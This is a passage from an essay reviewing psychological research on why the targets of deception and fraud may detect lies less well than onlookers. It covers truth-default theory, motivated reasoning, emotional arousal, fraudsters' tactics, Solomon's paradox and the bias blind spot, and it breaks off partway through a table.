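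Some people in London had doubts. Leo Marks, who ran SOE's codes, later wrote that the Dutch messages made him suspicious because they contained none of the coding mistakes that frightened agents made everywhere else. Two of the captured agents escaped in 1943 and returned to Britain to report the deception. But the Germans had sent a message saying that the two now worked for them, and the British locked them up. The Germans ended the deception in April 1944 with a mocking, unencrypted message.

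So each side was running false agents while believing in the other side's. This supports a narrower claim than Whaley's, because the people judging the messages may not have been skilled at deception themselves. The Abwehr officers who handled the captured radios in the Netherlands were not the ones in Madrid who read Garbo's reports, and MI5 was a separate organisation from SOE. To show that skill at deceiving doesn't protect a person, we would need cases in which the same people deceived others and fell for a similar trick.

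Whaley's evidence as a whole also makes deceivers look more successful than they are, because it is a collection of famous cases. A deception that changes the course of a battle gets into the history books, while one that an alert officer sees through may leave little trace. The collection also contains few naive victims for comparison, because the targets are mostly professional armies and intelligence services. Even if these are often deceived, amateurs might do much worse.

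The Double-Cross system itself includes a counterexample, because German agents tried to deceive MI5 and failed. Before MI5 could use these agents, it had to catch them or recognise the ones who offered to change sides, and it did this so well that it came to control nearly the whole German spy network in Britain. It was helped greatly by British codebreakers, who were reading the Abwehr's own messages, so MI5 often knew that an agent was coming and could see whether the Germans believed what he sent back. SOE's Dutch section, by contrast, had little to go on except its agents' messages, and it disregarded the missing security check that should have warned it.

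## Why being the target changes judgement

SOE's Dutch section had the clue it needed and still kept trusting its agents. A target can fail to use what he knows for several reasons. Some would make him worse at telling lies from truths, some would make him need more evidence before judging something a lie, and others would change only what he does, not what he believes.

### Nothing prompts suspicion

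According to communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people don't normally consider whether what they hear is true until something prompts them to, such as a fact that doesn't fit. This goes further than truth bias, which also affects people who are actively trying to judge whether someone is lying. Levine thinks the default serves people well, because most of what they hear is honest.

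Levine's favourite example, in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021), comes from psychology experiments in which a research assistant poses as another participant. He says the real participants almost never suspect the impostor, so their accuracy is close to zero, not 54%. This claim rests on a researcher's general experience rather than a count, but these participants are the targets of the deception, and nobody has asked them to look for a lie.

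In a recognition test, participants have to judge whether something is deceptive, which alerts them to the possibility. The same problem affects research on the "illusory truth effect", in which people judge a statement as more true if they have met it before. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, note that experimenters often warn participants that some statements will be false, which rarely happens in life. They found that expecting falsehoods reduced the effect.

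Prompting people to suspect deception seems to help them tell the deceptive from the genuine when there is evidence they can check, and otherwise only to make them readier to judge something deceptive. Levine reports that when people judge strangers' statements, suspicion makes them better at identifying lies but worse at identifying truths, and the two effects cancel out. But in *Phishing for the Truth*, participants who knew that the study was about phishing were better at telling phishing emails from genuine ones. An email contains an address that a suspicious reader can check, while a stranger's face offers very little evidence. Participants with formal training in information systems did worse overall in that experiment, so training did not provide the same benefit as knowing what the study was about.

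Stel and colleagues reported in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (2020) that distrust led people to judge truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars. They attributed this to false beliefs about how liars behave. Levine doubts this, because signs such as blinking don't reliably indicate either lying or honesty, so relying on them should reduce accuracy to chance but not below it. Stel and van Dijk stood by the finding in *Response* (2021).

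A missing prompt could also change who does best. Ana and Bo, two of the invented people whose scores illustrated level and rank, had a d′ of 2.0 and 1.5 as onlookers. With neutral thresholds, they would catch 84% and 77% of the frauds in a test. Suppose that in their own inboxes Ana stops to think about one email in ten and Bo about one in three, whether or not the email is a fraud. Ana would then catch about 8% of the frauds and Bo about 26%, although both are as skilled as before. Ana's false alarms would also fall, from 16% to 1.6%, giving her a d′ of only 0.77, so her inattention could be mistaken for a loss of skill.

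The psychologist Chris Street disputes the idea that belief is the default. He argues that when people have no good clues, they make an informed guess from the context, and guess "true" because most statements are true. Street and Kingstone found that people whose attention was under strain showed no bias towards believing if they could answer that they were unsure. This is a good objection to the idea that people automatically believe what they hear, but it matters less for someone reading an email, who may be unsure and still has to decide whether to click.

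On either account, an unprompted onlooker would be fooled too. Lacking a prompt puts targets at a disadvantage only because onlookers are more likely to get one.

### Wanting it to be true

People often demand more evidence for a conclusion they dislike than for one they like, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students test their own saliva with a paper strip that supposedly detected an enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed colour. Students who believed this was bad news waited longer for a change and were more likely to repeat the test than those who believed it was good news.

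Someone who appears to have won a prize doesn't want it to be a fraud. He may need more evidence of fraud than a friend with nothing to win, which means his threshold is higher. If he also stops looking once he finds a reason to believe, he will be worse at telling frauds from real prizes. The saliva experiment is evidence that people generally question bad news more than good news, but its participants weren't judging whether another person was lying.

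A large prize can also change what people do without changing what they believe. Some of the victims the Exeter psychologists interviewed for the Office of Fair Trading had noticed something wrong with the offer but sent money as a long-odds gamble. Suppose a letter asks for £20 to release a prize of £100,000. A reader who is 99.9% sure it is a fraud still gives it a one in 1,000 chance of being genuine, which makes the prize worth £100 to him on average. He would correctly call the letter a fraud in a recognition test, but he is wrong to think that one in 1,000 such letters pays out.

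Experiments with fake sweepstakes letters fit this description. In the 2018 study by Wood and colleagues that found no link with skill at numbers, almost half of the participants were at least somewhat willing to call the number in the letter. They were less willing when the fee for claiming the prize was higher, and their ratings of the benefits and risks best predicted their willingness. This doesn't show whether the ratings or the willingness came first, because people who want a prize may persuade themselves that the risk is small.

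But victims are not necessarily careless. In the Exeter research, they reported putting more thought into the scam than non-victims did. The psychologists suggest this may be because many non-victims threw the letters away almost unread, while the victims were already becoming involved. The finding also fits the idea that people can work hard at finding reasons to believe.

### Fear, excitement and hurry

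Fraudsters often try to excite or frighten people. *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults* (Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues, 2017) tested whether this works, using a rigged computer game. The players, 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 aged 30 to 40, had to press a key quickly when a star appeared. In one version they lost a large sum, such as $5, and then slowly won money to the sound of applause or a cash register. In another they won a large sum and then slowly lost money to booing or a buzzer. A third version had small stakes and no sounds.

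After each of eight rounds, the players looked for 30 seconds at an advertisement that the US Federal Trade Commission had classed as misleading. They then rated how much they believed one of its claims and how likely they would be to buy the product if cost didn't matter. Excitement and distress both made people more willing to buy, but neither significantly affected how much they believed the claim. The effects were similar in the two age groups.

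If this result is right, arousal mainly affects people's decisions rather than their beliefs. Researchers would have missed the effect if they had asked these players only whether the advertisements were true.

The evidence has some large gaps, though. The main analysis includes only the people whose emotions changed as intended, which was 89 of 161 in the two emotional versions. After this selection, random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison, because people who are easily excited by a game may also be easily tempted by a product. The researchers also showed no honest advertisements, so they can't rule out that the players became keener to buy anything. And the game caused the emotion, whereas in a fraud the deceiver's story causes it.

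There is some evidence that strong feelings also affect discrimination. Kircanski and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which Wang and others found that people who attended to the emotional triggers in a phishing email put less effort into reading it and noticed fewer signs of deception. A deadline should have a similar effect by leaving less time to look.

Kircanski and colleagues cite Lerner's finding that fear made people more pessimistic about risks, while anger made them more optimistic. Fear may therefore make people more cautious, but caution only helps if it is directed at the right thing. The callers who frightened Charlotte Cowles made handing over her savings seem like the safe choice.

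### Closeness

The communication researchers Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks proposed in 1986 that people get worse at detecting a partner's lies as the relationship develops. In their model, closeness makes people more confident that they can tell when the other person is lying. That confidence makes them more inclined to believe that person, which makes them less accurate. Levine credits them with inventing the term "truth bias".

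The last step in the model doesn't require a loss of discrimination. In a test with equal numbers of lies and truths, someone with a d′ of 1 and a neutral threshold gets 69% right. Omar, the trusting email-sorter, had almost the same d′ but got 62%, only because he needed so much convincing before calling something a lie. If people become more like Omar as they fall in love, their accuracy will drop in the laboratory, though it may rise at home if their partners are nearly always honest.

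McCornack and Levine later tried to counteract this trust by making people suspicious of their romantic partners. The warning reduced truth bias, but even the most suspicious group believed their partners more often than not. But closeness doesn't always lower accuracy. In the experiment by Burgoon and colleagues, friends trusted the speaker more than strangers did but were no worse at judging the answers.

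This mechanism clearly affects targets differently from onlookers when the onlookers don't know the deceiver. A fraudster can create closeness, as in a romance fraud that begins with weeks of compliments, or exploit the target's existing closeness to a colleague by writing in that colleague's name.

*The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation* reports a study in which people judged emotional pleas, some of them from murderers who were lying. Those with a greater truth bias tended to donate more to the lying murderers. This correlation can't show that trust caused the giving, but it does suggest that people's threshold for calling someone a liar, as measured by their verdicts, is related to how they behave.

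### What the deceiver chooses

The causes described so far lie in the target's own mind. But a target can also do worse than an onlooker because he faces lies that are harder to detect, since the deceiver decides who sees which lie.

Suppose a man sees through 19 out of 20 frauds in a recognition test. A fraudster who picks one of the 20 at random will fool him one time in 20, but one who knows him well enough to pick the fraud he misses will fool him every time, even though the man's skill hasn't changed. People's average score over many lies is therefore a poor guide to how they will do against the lie most likely to fool them.

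Deceivers can also choose who tells the lie. Levine finds that some people seem honest to almost everyone, whether or not they are. Experimenters usually take whoever volunteers and tell them to lie, but a criminal call centre can keep the callers people believe and dismiss the rest.

Fraudsters can also select their victims. In 2012 the computer scientist Cormac Herley argued that some tell an obviously absurd story about a Nigerian fortune because it puts off everyone except the most credulous. Each reply takes them hours of work, he said, so the story saves them from wasting time on people who will never pay. Onlookers who laugh at such an email correctly recognise it as a scam, but it was never likely to work on them. According to the Office of Fair Trading, people who have fallen for one scam are put on a "suckers list" and hear from other scammers.

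A deceiver also chooses what evidence to show. In an old swindle, a supposed stock market expert writes to 1,024 people. He tells half of them that a share will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. The next week he writes only to the 512 who received the correct prediction, and divides them in the same way. After ten weeks, one person has seen ten correct predictions, which would happen by luck only once in 1,024. If this person concludes that the expert can predict the market, he has reasoned sensibly from the evidence he was shown. An onlooker who read the same ten letters would be just as impressed, but someone who could see all the letters would understand the trick at once.

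Deceivers also hide their reasons for lying. According to *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, most people who read statements about sexual harassment without further context judged them true. Learning that the speaker had a motive to lie made readers more doubtful, unless the statement was high quality. A deceiver who has time to prepare can conceal the motive and improve the statement.

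Finally, a deceiver who is talking to the target can respond to doubts as they arise. The experiments on conversation found little sign that this made targets worse at telling lies from truths, but the liars in those experiments were students, who had much less practice than a professional fraudster.

### Small steps and secrecy

Fraudsters usually make smaller requests before asking for someone's savings, and agreeing to a small request can make people more likely to agree to a large one. In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put up a large, ugly sign about careful driving in their front gardens. Only 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had already agreed to display a tiny sign on the same subject.

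Nobody lied to these householders about the sign, so a small first step can change what people do without affecting their ability to recognise deception. Later it may affect belief as well, because a man who has sent three payments can't decide that the fourth is a fraud without admitting that he has been foolish, whereas an onlooker who joins at that point has no such mistake to admit.

The Exeter psychologists found that scammers use small steps in this way. They also found that people who said they had responded to a scam before were more likely to show interest in another. Responding once may draw people in, but it is equally possible that some people are always easier to persuade.

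The psychologists also found it striking that some victims kept the matter from their family and friends, almost as if they knew they were being unwise and feared that somebody would confirm it. Secrecy removes onlookers who might have had a lower threshold and no payments to justify, but it doesn't change the target's own discrimination or threshold.

### Are people wiser about other people's problems?

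People may reason better about others' affairs than about their own. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, Grossmann and Kross (2014) named this idea after the biblical king who gave wise advice but managed his own life badly. If so, part of the onlooker's advantage may have nothing to do with deception.

Grossmann and Kross asked 104 students, all in relationships, to imagine either that their own partner had confessed to being unfaithful or that a close friend's partner had. The students then answered questions about how they were thinking. The researchers counted it as wise to recognise the limits of one's knowledge, look for a compromise, consider other people's perspectives and see several ways that things might turn out. Students who thought about a friend scored about one standard deviation higher on wise reasoning than those who thought about themselves.

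In a second experiment with 120 students, some thought about the situation in the first person, asking "Why am I feeling this way?" Others took a more distant view by using their own name and "he" or "she". The table gives the average scores, on a scale where zero is the average for everyone.

| | Own problem | Friend's problem |
|---|---|---|
| First person | −0.58 | 0.20 |
| Distant view | 0.15 | 0.35 |

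Only the students who thought about their own problem in the first person did badly. When students took the distant view, the gap was no longer significant. A third experiment gave 469 adults a story about betrayal by a friend or relative. The distant view reduced the gap but may not have closed it (p = 0.071). Adults over 60 showed the same gap as those under 40.

Grossmann and Kross pooled the last two experiments and found no significant difference between people who took a distant view of their own problem and people who considered someone else's. But the 95% interval ran from −0.98 to 1.28 standard deviations, which is wide enough to include a gap as large as the original one, so it is too early to say that distance eliminates the gap.

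Frank and MacDonald (2018) recalculated the second experiment's results from the original data. They reproduced the published figures using the original researchers' code and help, but some figures did not match in different software. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but the check included no new participants.

New participants showed a smaller gap between judgements of their own conflicts and of a friend's. Huynh, Oakes and colleagues (2017), in *The Wisdom in Virtue*, asked 267 students to think about a real conflict, either their own or a friend's, and rate how useful wise strategies would be. The two groups' ratings differed by a little under half a standard deviation. When 356 adults rated both kinds of conflict, their ratings differed significantly for only two of the five types of strategy, by about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale.

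The usual explanation for the benefit of distance is also in doubt. Grossmann and Kross relate their findings to construal-level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that feel far away. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a presentation at a meeting of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, reports that 19 of 20 published studies of the theory failed to replicate with much larger samples. These replications did not test Solomon's paradox directly, but their failure weakens one reason for expecting distance to help.

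Even if the gap in wisdom were reliable, we could infer little about fraud from it, because nobody in these experiments had to work out who was lying. Looking for a compromise and considering the other side's point of view are good habits in a quarrel with a friend, but they could cost someone money when the other side is a fraudster.

Experiments on arguments come closer to the question. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues had people solve reasoning problems and write down their reasons. The participants then assessed what were presented as other people's answers and reasons, though one set was their own. Among those who didn't notice, more than half (56% in one experiment and 58% in another) rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it when it was wrong than when it was right, which suggests they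 had become better at telling good arguments from bad ones, not just harsher.

People's tendency to examine others' arguments more carefully than their own should help targets question what a deceiver tells them. It protects them less when the deceiver gets them to supply the argument themselves. When Troy Hunt's password manager left the boxes empty on a fake page, he thought of an innocent explanation himself. A friend who had heard it from him might have examined it more carefully. This idea is inferred from research on puzzles, not fraud, but it would explain why a good story leaves some gaps for the target to fill.

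### What the target has that an onlooker lacks

Hugo Mercier, one of Trouche's co-authors, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than psychologists tend to assume. If listeners were easily misled, they would have done better to stop listening, and human communication could not have lasted. He concludes that people evolved to check what they hear against what they already know, to weigh the reasons for it, and to consider who is speaking and what that person wants. He also argues that propaganda and advertising change far fewer minds than their makers hope, and that many of the absurd things people say they believe, such as rumours, have little effect on what they do.

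On this view, being the target should often help. A target has more to lose from a mistake, so she has more reason to check. She also knows her own affairs and can question the speaker. Although Levine argues that people believe others by default, he agrees with much of this. He holds that people detect deception far better than in the usual experiments when they can check facts, consider motives and draw on what they know. He disagrees mainly about how often people start checking without a trigger.

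Fraud statistics give Mercier some support. In the Chinese household survey, only about 6% of people who had encountered fraud had lost money, so most targets must have ignored it, recognised it or been lucky. The sweepstakes experiments also suggest that people become more careful when a mistake would cost them more.

His argument applies less well to a stranger the target will never hear from again. Checking who is speaking works against a neighbour known for lying, but someone impersonating a bank exploits the trust the real bank has earned. Having more at stake helps only if the target knows something is at stake, and Cowles thought she was protecting her savings.

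Fraud can also be profitable even if people are hard to fool on average. If 9,999 of every 10,000 recipients ignore an email, a fraudster who sends it to a million people still finds 100 victims. That low rate is much less reassuring for someone a deceiver has singled out and is prepared to work on for weeks.

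## Seeing bias in others but not in oneself

People who believe they are hard to fool have less reason to check what they hear. Most people also think they are less biased than others, which could make even someone skilled at detecting deception less alert when she is the target.

### The bias blind spot and similar beliefs

The bias blind spot is the tendency to see oneself as less biased than other people. To measure it, psychologists describe a bias, then ask people how strongly they show it themselves and how strongly the average person does. The score is the rating for the average person minus the rating for oneself.

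Some people really are less biased than average, so a positive score doesn't prove that someone is wrong. But if nearly everyone in a group claims to be less biased than the group's typical member, many of them must be mistaken.

The bias blind spot is easy to confuse with several other beliefs. The examples in this table are invented.

| Belief | What the person misjudges | Example |
|---|---|---|
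| Bias blind spot | How biased she is compared with others | She thinks charm affects other people's judgement of a salesman but not hers |
| Overconfidence | How good she is at something | She expects to spot nine scam emails in ten and spots six |
| Optimism about one's own risks | How likely something bad is to happen to her | She thinks fraudsters are less likely to get her savings than her neighbours' |
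| Third-person effect | How much a message sways her compared with others | She thinks a misleading advertisement will persuade other viewers but not her |

A person can hold one of these beliefs without the others. Someone may admit that she is as susceptible to flattery as anyone, but feel safe from fraud because she has no savings.

The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the third-person effect in 1983. In one of his examples, Japanese aircraft dropped leaflets on Iwo Jima in the Second World War, urging black American soldiers with white officers not to risk their lives in a white man's war. Davison found no sign that the leaflets had influenced the soldiers, but the unit withdrew the next day. Apparently the officers expected the leaflets to work on other people. Of the four beliefs, the third-person effect is the closest to thinking that one is hard to deceive, but most research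 on it concerns the mass media rather than lies told to a particular person.

### The first studies

*The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) began with a survey of 24 Stanford students. They rated how strongly they and the average American showed each of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

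Students at a famous university might have good grounds to think they reason better than most Americans, so the researchers asked 30 students in the next year's class to compare themselves with their classmates instead. The gap shrank from 1.44 points to 0.80 and was significant for only four of the eight biases.

The students in the first survey also rated one of their parents. They rated that parent about as biased as themselves, except on one bias, where they rated themselves as more biased. So people may be claiming to be less biased than a vague "average person" without thinking they are less biased than everyone they know.

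In the third survey, 76 travellers at San Francisco airport compared themselves with the other travellers there that day. The researchers had added some tendencies that people usually notice in themselves eventually, such as underestimating how long a job will take. On average, the travellers rated themselves 0.53 points less prone than others to the biases that are hard to notice, which is about a quarter of the way from "same" to "slightly less" on the scale. For the tendencies that people usually notice, the gap was only 0.04 points.

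One of these noticeable tendencies was having too much faith in strangers' good intentions. This is much closer to gullibility than any of the original eight biases, so the result casts some doubt on the idea that people think they are harder to deceive than others. But the 0.04 is an average over eight tendencies, and the answers about trusting strangers may have differed from the rest.

Pronin and colleagues also tested whether people recognise a bias they have just shown. They asked 91 students to rate themselves against other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves as better than average overall. The students then read that most people overrate themselves. Only 19 of the 79 accepted that their ratings were too flattering, while the other 60 said they had been accurate or too modest. If about half of the 91 students really were better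 than average, at least 14 of those 60 were wrong.

The last experiment compared the bias people saw in themselves with the bias they saw in a partner. Twenty pairs of students took a fake test of "social intelligence", and the experimenter told one student in each pair that he had done well and the other that he had done badly. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test was more valid than his partner did. These students then judged how far each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave their partners 4.30 and themselves 3.57.

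This is better evidence than the surveys because the students were judging a real person's behaviour. But the difference came mainly from the students with high scores, who thought their unsuccessful partners were making excuses. The students with low scores saw about as much bias in themselves as in their partners. Everyone also had a partner with the opposite result, so the experiment can't show whether people would have excused themselves but not someone who had behaved the same way.

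### Judging oneself by introspection

People may see less bias in themselves than in others because they use different evidence for each. They check their own thoughts for bias, but they can't examine anyone else's, so they judge other people by what they do. A manager who hires a charming candidate remembers thinking about his qualifications and concludes that his charm made no difference. Her colleague has noticed that she always hires charming people.

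Introspection is a poor way to find bias because many biases work unconsciously. In *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, Pronin (2007) adds that people also miss their own bias because they assume they see the world as it is. When someone disagrees with them, they conclude that the other person must be biased.

This explanation would also apply to deception. A man who trusts a caller because of his confident voice may look for the reason and find only that the story made sense. A friend who has watched him trust one confident stranger after another would have better evidence of the real reason, without being any better at spotting lies.

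Pronin and Kugler tested the explanation in 2007 by asking people how they had judged themselves and others. People said they relied more on introspection when judging themselves, and more on how people generally behave when judging others.

However, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) found only weak support for this in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, when they asked 404 Americans and Canadians the same questions. Participants reported relying mainly on general behaviour to judge both themselves and others, though this preference was slightly weaker when they judged themselves. Differences in how people used the two strategies explained only about 1% of the variation in their blind spots. People may be bad at reporting how they reach such judgements, so these results are better evidence of how people think they judge than of how they actually do.

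### Replications and an alternative explanation

The basic finding has held up well. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated parts of the original research in three preregistered experiments with 969 people. Participants again rated themselves as less biased than others. Unlike the original participants, they also claimed to have fewer ordinary shortcomings than others, such as procrastination, but this gap was smaller than the gap for biases. This fits the idea that people find it easier to deny faults they can't see, though wanting to look good probably also plays a part.

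Mandel and colleagues found a blind spot for all 18 biases in two experiments with 1,057 people altogether. The overall gap was 0.45 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.40 in the second.

They think the way researchers ask the question may produce much of this gap. Participants usually read that psychologists have found a certain bias in people, then rate how much the average person and they themselves show it. Participants who believe the psychologists should rate the average person high, but they learn much less about themselves from the same statement. In the first experiment, 74% of participants rated others above the middle of the scale and 50% rated themselves above it. Self-ratings also varied more than ratings of others, as expected if the statement limits what people can sensibly say about others.

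If Mandel and colleagues are right, the blind spot may have little effect outside these experiments. But their explanation may account for only part of the gap, and probably not all of it, because travellers in the San Francisco survey read similar descriptions of all the tendencies and said they were less prone than others only to those that are hard to notice.

Forensic examiners, who compare fingerprints, documents and other evidence for the courts, show a similar pattern. In 2017 Kukucka and colleagues published a survey of 403 examiners in 21 countries. About seven in ten agreed that bias was a concern in forensic science as a whole, but only about a quarter thought it influenced their own judgements. The survey doesn't show which examiners were wrong, but it does show that people who judge evidence professionally can still believe that bias mainly affects others.

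### Intelligence and the blind spot

West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, found that people with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, a slightly stronger tendency to see themselves as less biased than others.

Most biases are weaker in people with higher cognitive ability, but the blind spot is an exception. A magazine article about the research by West and colleagues gave the impression that clever people are more biased. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the website LessWrong, points out that the researchers did not say this.

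People with higher cognitive ability might be right to say they are less biased. Mandel and colleagues tested this with tasks that measured six biases directly. Higher cognitive ability again correlated with a larger blind spot, at 0.20 in both experiments. At that strength, about 56 of every 100 people in the more able half would also be in the half with the larger blind spots. More able people showed less bias on three of the tasks, but this didn't explain their larger blind spots.

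Mandel and colleagues also found that the same correlation had different sources in their two experiments. In the first, more able people rated themselves as less biased, but in the second they rated other people as more biased. A score that subtracts one rating from the other does not show this difference.

In *Bias Blind Spot*, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) developed a scale covering 14 biases to measure how much individuals differ in their tendency to see more bias in others than in themselves. In a sample of 661 Americans, people rated the average American as more biased than themselves by an average of 1.48 points on a seven-point scale. About 85% rated themselves as clearly less biased than the average American, and one person rated themselves as clearly more biased. When 83 people from an earlier sample retook the test eight days later, their two scores correlated at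 0.80, so the blind spot seems to be a fairly stable trait.

Scopelliti and colleagues found a less consistent link between ability and the blind spot than West and colleagues did. People who did well on trick questions that require careful thought had somewhat smaller blind spots (r = −0.23), as did people with more education, while people who enjoyed thinking hard had slightly larger ones (r = 0.16). General decision-making skill was unrelated to the blind spot. Scores on a test of how well people judge the limits of their own knowledge were also unrelated to it (r = 0.06), which is good evidence that the blind spot is different from overconfidence.

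The blind spot is also more than a habit of thinking well of oneself. People with large blind spots rated themselves higher than others did at easy tasks such as using a computer mouse, but lower at hard ones such as juggling and programming. They seem to judge their own ability without considering how easy or hard the task is for other people.

### Ignoring advice

People who think others are more biased than they are should be less willing to take their advice. To test this, Scopelliti and colleagues asked 178 people to estimate the weights of 30 household objects from photographs and dimensions. After each guess, participants saw what they thought was another participant's guess and could change their own. The researchers measured how far they moved towards it:

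weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

If someone guesses 10 kilograms, sees a guess of 20 and changes her answer to 13, she has moved three-tenths of the way towards the advice, so her weight on advice is 0.3. People with larger blind spots gave less weight to the advice, but only by about 0.05 for each standard deviation of blind spot, even in the analysis that gave the larger effect. In its account of the research, Carnegie Mellon University also reports that people with large blind spots learned least from training intended to reduce bias.

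The target of a fraud could lose money by ignoring advice, since a friend who isn't involved may be the one person able to stop a payment. But a fraudster often gives advice too, and a target who discounts other people's advice may discount his. Which effect matters more would depend on whom she thinks is biased. A woman who has come to trust a fraudster may ignore her brother's warning because she thinks he has always been suspicious of strangers. The experiment on guessing a statue's weight can't show whether this happens, because nobody in it was trying to mislead anyone.

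### Could the blind spot make skilled people easier to deceive?

The blind spot suggests an argument for why skill as an onlooker might not protect a target:

1. People who are good at detecting deception think they are less open to influence than others.
2. Their skill doesn't remove this belief.
3. The belief makes them less careful.
4. As a result, they fall for more deceptions than their skill would suggest.

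People who believe they are less open to influence than others may be right, especially if they are skilled. If an investigator catches twice as many frauds as her colleagues, she is right to think that she is harder to fool, at least when she is checking carefully. The argument applies to her only if she overestimates her advantage or uses it as a reason not to check.

Skilled detectors may not believe they are better than average. The psychologists Shane Littrell and Jonathan Fugelsang studied how well people detect "bullshit" (statements that sound impressive but mean little) and how good they think they are at it. According to PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals the bullshit blind spot* (2023), the worst detectors were very overconfident and thought they were better than average, while the best underestimated their performance. The best detectors thought they were worse than average,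 as the University of Waterloo's *Illuminating human bias and our ability to be misled* also describes.

Part of this result could appear even if people had no idea how good they were. Suppose everyone guesses they will get 60% right, while the worst group gets 40% and the best gets 80%. The worst group would overestimate themselves by 20 points and the best would underestimate themselves by the same amount. But if people had no idea how good they were, both groups would also rate themselves the same compared with other people. In Littrell and Fugelsang's study, the best detectors placed themselves below average and the worst placed themselves above it, which this explanation doesn't predict.

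This is the most direct evidence on whether skilled detectors think they are special, and it suggests they don't. But it concerns empty statements rather than lies, and the researchers caution that their work has focused on English-speaking people in Western countries. Someone could also doubt her skill at spotting nonsense and still feel sure that no salesman could influence her.

The evidence that skill doesn't remove the belief that one is less biased than others comes mostly from studies of intelligence and thinking style. West, Mandel and Scopelliti's teams didn't measure how well people detect deception. Fraud investigators have met many intelligent victims, so they may have more reason to think about their own weaknesses than clever people who have never studied fraud. Kukucka's forensic examiners were experts in judging evidence, but most of their work involves comparing samples,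 not deciding whether somebody is lying.

Training can change the belief directly. In an experiment reported in *Debiasing Decisions*, people either played a computer game or watched a video intended to reduce several biases, including the blind spot. A single session had a medium to large effect. But people who have learned to say they are as biased as everyone else may not behave differently when a fraudster calls.

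### Learning that you have been fooled

The most important part of the argument is whether people become less careful when they believe they are hard to fool. Coutinho and Sagarin (2007) relied on the idea that they do in *Instilling Resistance to Scarcity Advertisement*. They designed training against false claims that a product is about to run out, and tried to convince people that such claims could work on them.

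The training followed an influential set of experiments that Sagarin, Cialdini, Rice and Serna published in 2002. The researchers taught students to check whether the authority figures recommending products in advertisements were genuine. Some were real experts on the product, while others only looked like experts or knew about something else.

In the first experiment, trained students found the advertisements with false experts less persuasive than untrained students did, and those with real experts more persuasive. The training had improved their ability to tell the two apart, since a general increase in suspicion would have made both kinds less persuasive. In the second experiment, the benefit extended to advertisements the students hadn't seen before, lasted beyond the session and appeared outside the laboratory.

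The third experiment tested whether students had to believe that they were vulnerable themselves to benefit from the lesson. Some received the lesson with a statement that false experts can fool people. Others first judged an advertisement with a false expert, and the researchers then told them that if they had found it at all convincing, they had been fooled. A control group received no lesson. The students who had seen their own mistake resisted misleading advertisements better than either other group.

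Because the researchers assigned students to the groups at random, this is much stronger evidence than a correlation between overconfidence and fraud. It suggests that many people treat a warning about deception as meant for somebody else. But besides making people feel vulnerable, showing them their own mistake gives them feedback on an answer they have just thought about, and may embarrass them into paying attention. To separate these effects, researchers could have a further group study another student's mistake in the same detail. If feeling vulnerable is what matters, this group should resist less than students who were shown their own mistake.

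The researchers also didn't measure whether students bought anything, only how persuasive they found the advertisements. And they didn't compare students who were good at detecting deception with those who were bad at it, so the experiment can't show that feeling invulnerable is a particular problem for skilled people.

Simulated phishing is a rough test of the same approach outside a laboratory. An employee who clicks on a fake email and sees a training page learns at once that the email fooled her. Yet such pages did little good at UC San Diego Health or in Lain's larger trial. Many of the San Diego employees barely looked at the page, and some may have blamed the click on a busy morning, so these results don't refute the 2002 experiments. They do suggest that learning about one mistake may not make people careful for long.

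Research on the bias blind spot gives little support to the idea that the belief lowers people's guard. West and colleagues found that people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the classic biases. Mandel and colleagues found a link for only one of six biases, and people with larger blind spots showed less of that bias. However, many biases, such as letting an irrelevant number affect an estimate, are hard to avoid even when people are trying, whereas a person can guard against fraud by phoning her bank before sending money. Believing that she is hard to fool could therefore matter more for fraud than for these biases.

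### Overconfidence and being deceived

If people who think they are hard to fool are less careful, overconfident people should fall for more deceptions. Gamble and colleagues found this link for scams, and Canfield and colleagues found a similar link between misplaced confidence and malicious files. The Spanish survey of email fraud found no such link.

In 2021 Benjamin Lyons and colleagues surveyed more than 8,000 Americans about false news. About three-quarters overestimated how well they could tell true headlines from false ones compared with other people. The most overconfident were more willing to share false stories and, according to their browsing records, more likely to visit untrustworthy news sites.

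All of these findings are correlations. They are also hard to interpret, because overconfidence is the gap between how good people think they are and how good they are, so a high overconfidence score may just reflect low skill.

Suppose that confidence has no effect on whether people fall for scams and is unrelated to their skill, while skill has a correlation of −0.3 with falling for them. If confidence and skill vary equally, the correlation between overconfidence and falling for scams would be:

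0.3 / √2 = 0.21

Overconfident people might be deceived more often because they have less skill, even if their confidence does them no harm. To avoid confusing the two, researchers should measure confidence and skill separately and compare people with the same skill but different confidence.

Some people may also claim more confidence than they feel. PsyPost's *Overconfidence in bullshit detection linked to cognitive blind spots and narcissistic traits* reports that researchers asked whether overconfidence is sometimes a way of influencing others. For example, a man who boasts to his friends that nobody could scam him may still check his bank statements every week.

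Even a harmful belief might not cancel out all of an expert's skill. Consider an expert with a d′ of 2 and a neutral threshold. Suppose she needs more evidence before she suspects a message because she thinks she is hard to fool, and this raises her threshold, c, from 0 to 0.5. The table compares her with a novice who has a d′ of 1.

| Person | d′ | c | Frauds caught | Genuine messages rejected |
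|---|---|---|---|---|
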